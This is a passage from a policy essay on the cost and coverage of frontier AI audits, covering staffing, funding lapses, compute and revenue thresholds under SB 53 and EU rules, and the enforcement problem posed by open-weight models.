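Recruitment would be the first problem. Raising the pay of 35 technical staff from $400,000 to $1 million would add $21 million a year, which a rich government could easily afford. But few governments let a safety inspector earn several times as much as a minister. Higher pay also wouldn't quickly increase the number of people who can judge a test for biological weapons risk. If the EU, Britain and the United States all raised their offers at once, they would partly be hiring from each other and from the independent groups they want as auditors.

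Giving the UK's AI Security Institute and California's Office of Emergency Services new legal powers of access would cost far less than hiring new staff and would probably reveal more.

Some of the methods for AAL-3 and AAL-4 don't exist yet. Research money should help develop them, and Brundage and colleagues recommend trials of both levels with the most advanced companies. But a larger appropriation can't shorten the years of observation that AAL-3 depends on.

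Continuous monitoring also needs uninterrupted funding. In October 2025, a lapse in federal funding closed most of the IRS for 24 business days, and the agency sent home about 1,307 employees of the division that oversees charities, according to TIGTA. A five-week delay matters little to a charity examination that takes many months, but it would matter much more to an AI regulator, because a developer could train or release a new model in that time. Industry fees would help if the law let the agency spend them during a shutdown.

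### How the coverage problem could return

The case for depth over coverage depends on the number of developers staying small. Epoch AI projected that there would be around 30 notable models above SB 53's computing threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The first came out in February 2025, so the projection implies about 15 new models a year until 2027 and an average of nearly 60 a year from then until 2030. At $1 million each, the cost of AAL-2 audits for all of them would rise from about $15 million to almost $60 million a year. The projection may be too low, because Epoch AI expects to miss more models as the threshold falls further behind the leading edge and companies publicize models near it less.

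Raising the threshold would keep the list short. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU's 2023 threshold, and that experts and EU governments wanted the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Updating it makes sense if the extra models are ordinary by current standards. But ordinary models keep getting more capable, and one that is harmless compared with the best models of 2030 could still be more dangerous than anything lawmakers had in mind.

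SB 53's revenue test has a similar drawback. A small developer with one powerful model may have no safety team, so it is more likely to be incompetent than a large one. If many such companies appear, the regulator will know less about them than about large developers, even though they need its help more. The test does spare small companies a lot of paperwork, and a startup with 20 employees would struggle to host an AAL-2 audit.

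Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make enforcement harder. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best of them, led by GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, were only six to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability. If that gap holds, a dangerous skill that first appears in a well-guarded closed model will appear in an open-weight model about half a year later. Thousands of people will then be able to download that model, remove its safeguards and run it on computers the regulator doesn't know about. A regulator can audit the original developer before it releases the weights, if that developer is within its legal reach, but it can't realistically audit everyone who modifies the model afterwards.

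Varying the depth of audits would cost less. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for any developer whose systems are within about a year of the best, and AAL-2 for the most advanced developers. They suggest the second group might include companies that had a system within three months of the best during the past year. By Epoch AI's measure of hacking ability, the leading open-weight developers would fall into the AAL-1 group. AAL-1 suits them fairly well because it tests what a model can do with its safeguards off, and anyone who downloads the weights can turn those safeguards off. Auditing 20 such developers once a year, in addition to the ten in the $57.5 million estimate, would cost another $9 million plus some staff.

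Those 20 developers would get only an audit that a developer could pass by lying carefully. The regulator would also have to decide which of them to examine more closely, based on little more than the developers' own documents and a few weeks of testing.
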